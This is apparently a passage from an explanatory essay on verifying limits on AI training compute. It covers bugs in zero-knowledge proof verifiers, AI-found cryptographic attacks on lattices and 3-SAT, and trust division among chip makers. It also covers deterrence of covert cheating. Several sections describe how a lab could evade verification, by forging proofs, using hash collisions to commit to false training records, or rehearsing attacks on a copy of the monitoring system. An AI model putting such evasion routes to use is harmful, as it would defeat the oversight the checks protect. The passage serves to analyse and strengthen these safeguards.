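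Other flaws are ordinary programming mistakes. During a security audit, researchers found that one deployed verifier ignored part of the proof when calculating its last question, so a dishonest prover could forge proofs of false statements. The developers have fixed this. The earlier case of zkLLM, whose code accepted a proof after the weights had changed, was a similar mistake.

A forged proof looks exactly like a real one, so discovering a flaw would cast doubt on every proof made with the faulty software. The verifier's best remedy would be to ask for new proofs about the old records, so the lab would have to keep those records even after the verifier accepted the first proofs. Rivals who can meet regularly could also go back to asking questions live, which avoids Fiat–Shamir but convinces only the party asking.

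### AI as a codebreaker

People usually trust that a problem is hard because others have tried to solve it and failed. AI weakened that argument in late 2026, when it began to solve problems that people had worked on for decades.

In October an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve a 3-SAT puzzle grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 3-SAT, the solver must set each variable to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. Many researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that other problems were hard.

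The refutation doesn't by itself break a hash function. Anyone can rewrite reversing a hash as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the rewriting adds variables for each step of the hash. Suppose the puzzle has 50,000 variables. An algorithm that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would need about 2^3,200 steps on this puzzle, while guessing a 256-bit string takes at most 2^256. A much faster 3-SAT algorithm could still threaten the hash, and the refutation is a reason to be less confident that none exists.

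The second result, an attack, concerns cryptography already in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published findings about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use lattice problems to build *post-quantum* systems, which should withstand quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the attack with unreleased Claude models.

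The attack is a quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient to use. It shows that the difficulty of breaking these lattices grows much more slowly with their size than people had thought. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that this slower growth appears only at extremely large sizes. Size here means the lattice's degree, which is 256, 512 or 1,024 in the US standards.

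An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(0.3n) steps and a new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²). At n = 1,024, the old attack needs about 2^307 steps and the new one 2^1,000, so the new attack offers no advantage. At n = 8,192, the old attack needs about 2^2,458 steps and the new one 2^1,690, so the new attack is faster, though still far too slow to run.

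Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several cryptographers, who published their assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the computation needed to attack the current standards this way as "galactic", far more than the best earlier attacks need. The group expects improved attacks soon but doesn't know whether they will threaten systems in use. It recommends combining schemes that depend on different mathematics and making each scheme easy to replace.

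On 3 December the US standards agency, NIST (2026), said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to post-quantum systems faster. It also called for earlier projections to be re-examined, because AI's analytic abilities were improving so quickly. The National Security Agency, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI also urged a fast move, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026). Two days before NIST's statement, Ryan had written that anyone already using the lattice standards should do nothing for now, since changing keys in a hurry could cause more harm than the attack. The two are compatible, because NIST was mainly worried about organisations that still use older systems.

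For training proofs, the consequences depend on the mathematics behind each proof:

- *Hash-based proofs*, including those of the zkVM that Peigné and colleagues use as a reference, don't rely on lattices, so the new attack doesn't apply to them. Known quantum attacks on hash functions are also fairly weak.
- *Elliptic-curve proofs*, such as the short ones Zcash adopted, don't rely on lattices either. But a large quantum computer could forge them, and according to CIRG it could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. In many of these systems the secrecy is unconditional, so old proofs would keep their secrets even after forgery became possible.
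- *Homomorphic encryption*, which calculates on encrypted data, usually does rely on structured lattices, often with a higher degree than the standards use. Reviewers will want to look at it closely.

Hash functions also call for some caution. In the design by Peigné and colleagues, the chips hash intermediate values with Poseidon, a fairly new function that takes little computation to use inside a proof. The device on the network uses SHA-256, which is older and better studied. Poseidon is efficient because of its simple algebraic structure, and the lattice attack exploited structure of a different kind. Peigné and colleagues say another suitable function could replace Poseidon. Replacing it would protect future runs, but a lab that found a weakness before the change might already have committed to false records.

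### When the prover has the best codebreaker

People who choose a cryptographic system can usually assume that an attacker knows roughly as much mathematics as they do. But a compute limit would apply to the companies that build the strongest AI systems, and those systems may soon be the best in the world at breaking codes. The verifier would be relying on the difficulty of a problem that the prover was unusually well placed to solve.

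Suppose a lab's unreleased model found a way to make two files with the same hash. The lab could prepare an honest record and a false one with the same root, publish the root, and later reveal whichever record suited the verifier's question. Anthropic told outside cryptographers about its lattice attack two weeks before publishing it, but a lab that wanted to cheat would keep its discovery secret, and nobody else would know that the hash function was broken.

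Outsiders must also take the lab's word about failed attempts. CIRG reports Anthropic's statement that it found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and treats this, together with some supporting theorems, as meaningful evidence that they are secure. This is a sensible use of AI, since a strong attacker's failure is better evidence of security than a weak one's. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's statement as they can the theorems, because only the lab knows everything its model found.

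The verifier has some defences. It can require two commitments to each record, using unrelated hash functions, so that the lab would have to find two files that match under both. The design by Peigné and colleagues already does this for values that travel between machines, because those values appear in both the Poseidon records and the SHA-256 record of the network. The verifier can also keep physical evidence, such as power readings, which a lab can't alter by solving a mathematical problem. Several labs in different countries could also attack the chosen hash functions and publish what they found, so that the verifier would rely less on any one lab to report a weakness.

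Labs face the opposite danger, because a rival state may also have a powerful AI. The state could save everything a lab publishes and wait for a model that can decode it. Unconditionally hiding commitments protect the lab against this, however strong the model becomes. The verifier has no equally strong protection, because a short commitment can't be perfectly binding. If designers choose unconditionally hiding commitments, progress in AI codebreaking therefore threatens the reliability of the checks more than the secrecy of the labs.

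### Dividing and reducing trust

Gloria Z says that if nobody can audit secure hardware, using it has "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors". She adds that letting an auditor into a chip factory doesn't remove the need for trust, because everyone else then has to trust the auditor.

Even so, moving trust can be worthwhile. A lab has a reason to lie about an illegal training run, while a chip maker that sells to many countries has less to gain from helping the lab lie and could lose most of its customers if they found out. Moving trust to the chip maker helps less if its own government wants the lab to cheat, since that government could order the company to cooperate and keep quiet.

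The parties can also divide trust so that no single company or state can betray it. Suppose each chip maker has a 5 per cent chance of secretly signing a false report. If a report needs signatures from three makers, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three would sign a false one is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. If all three are in one country and its government can compel them, the chance may still be close to 5 per cent. Gloria Z therefore thinks a treaty that relied only on makers in the same country would probably be unacceptable. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same idea to network taps, which would ideally consist of several simple devices that come from separate supply chains and check one another's hashes.

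Dividing trust among three makers can leave an honest lab without a valid report. If each maker has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to sign or suffering a breakdown, the chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. Dividing trust may also put the lab's secrets at greater risk. If all three makers' chips process a full copy of the data, one faulty chip is enough to leak it. Secret sharing would avoid this, but it is too slow for training a large model.

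Better design can also reduce what must be trusted. Gloria Z mentions *physically unclonable functions*, which derive a chip's identity from tiny accidental differences in its silicon, as a way to avoid relying on keys that the chipmaker created. *A system overview* would use them only as an extra layer of defence, because its author doubts that anyone can soon rule out tampering without guards. It relies more on giving critical jobs to very simple machines.

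### Making betrayal costly

A verifier may not need to make cheating impossible if the risk of being caught is enough to deter it. Shavit assumes that the prover is a covert adversary, willing to cheat only if it can appear compliant. Aumann and Lindell introduced this model to cryptography in 2007, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, because the two usual models were a poor fit for real life. Semi-honest security assumes that every party follows the protocol, which is too much to expect of a determined rival, and malicious security was very inefficient. They thought that many companies and governments fell between the two, since being caught would damage their reputation.

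Their definition sets a *deterrence factor*, ε, which is the minimum probability with which the protocol must catch a party that tries to cheat. This probability applies to each attempt rather than across all runs, because a party that cheated in only one run in a hundred could never be caught in more than 1 per cent of runs.

In their example, two parties calculate a joint result using a scrambled program that one of them prepares. A dishonest preparer could scramble the wrong program, so the preparer has to make two copies. The other party opens one at random to check it and uses the remaining one. If one copy is false, the chance of catching it is 1/2. With ten copies, nine of them opened, the chance is 9/10. The marble test for warheads works the same way. The simplest version of this protection takes only about twice as much work as a protocol that assumes everyone follows the instructions.

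Aumann and Lindell stress that cheating can still succeed. A party that takes the risk and escapes may learn the other's secrets or change the result. Whether it takes the risk depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and *A system overview* expresses this as a simple condition. Cheating doesn't pay when

p × C > G

where p is the chance of detection, C is the cost of being caught and G is the expected gain. Suppose a secret training run would be worth $2 billion to a lab and the verifier has a 10 per cent chance of detecting it. The penalty must then exceed $20 billion. If the chance of detection rises to 90 per cent, a penalty of about $2.2 billion is enough.

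Repeated cheating is easier to deter. A lab that has to break the rules 20 times, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught each time, will be caught with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. This gives the defender an advantage it lacks against ordinary hackers, who can fail many times and try again. But a lab may need only one hidden run. A state can also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise in secret until it finds an attack that works reliably, so the real chance of detection may be lower than the designers believe.

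The evidence must also convince whoever imposes the penalty. Aumann and Lindell require that the protocol never accuse an honest party, but a data centre can't meet that standard, because faulty chips sometimes produce wrong results. A lab caught cheating will blame faulty chips. If other governments would believe the accusation only half the time, the useful value of p falls by half, and the $20 billion penalty in the example must double to $40 billion. Some cryptographic protocols give the honest party evidence of cheating that outsiders can check. These help when the cheating happens inside the protocol, but they can't show who owned an undeclared data centre.

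A domestic regulator can set C by law and collect it through the courts. Between states, C might be sanctions, the loss of chip imports, or rivals resuming their own training, and each of these also hurts the states that impose it. A small state that depended on imported chips would have good reason to fear these penalties. A state that expected AI to give it lasting military superiority might value G above any penalty others could credibly threaten. Better detection would not deter that state, but it would give the others more time to respond.
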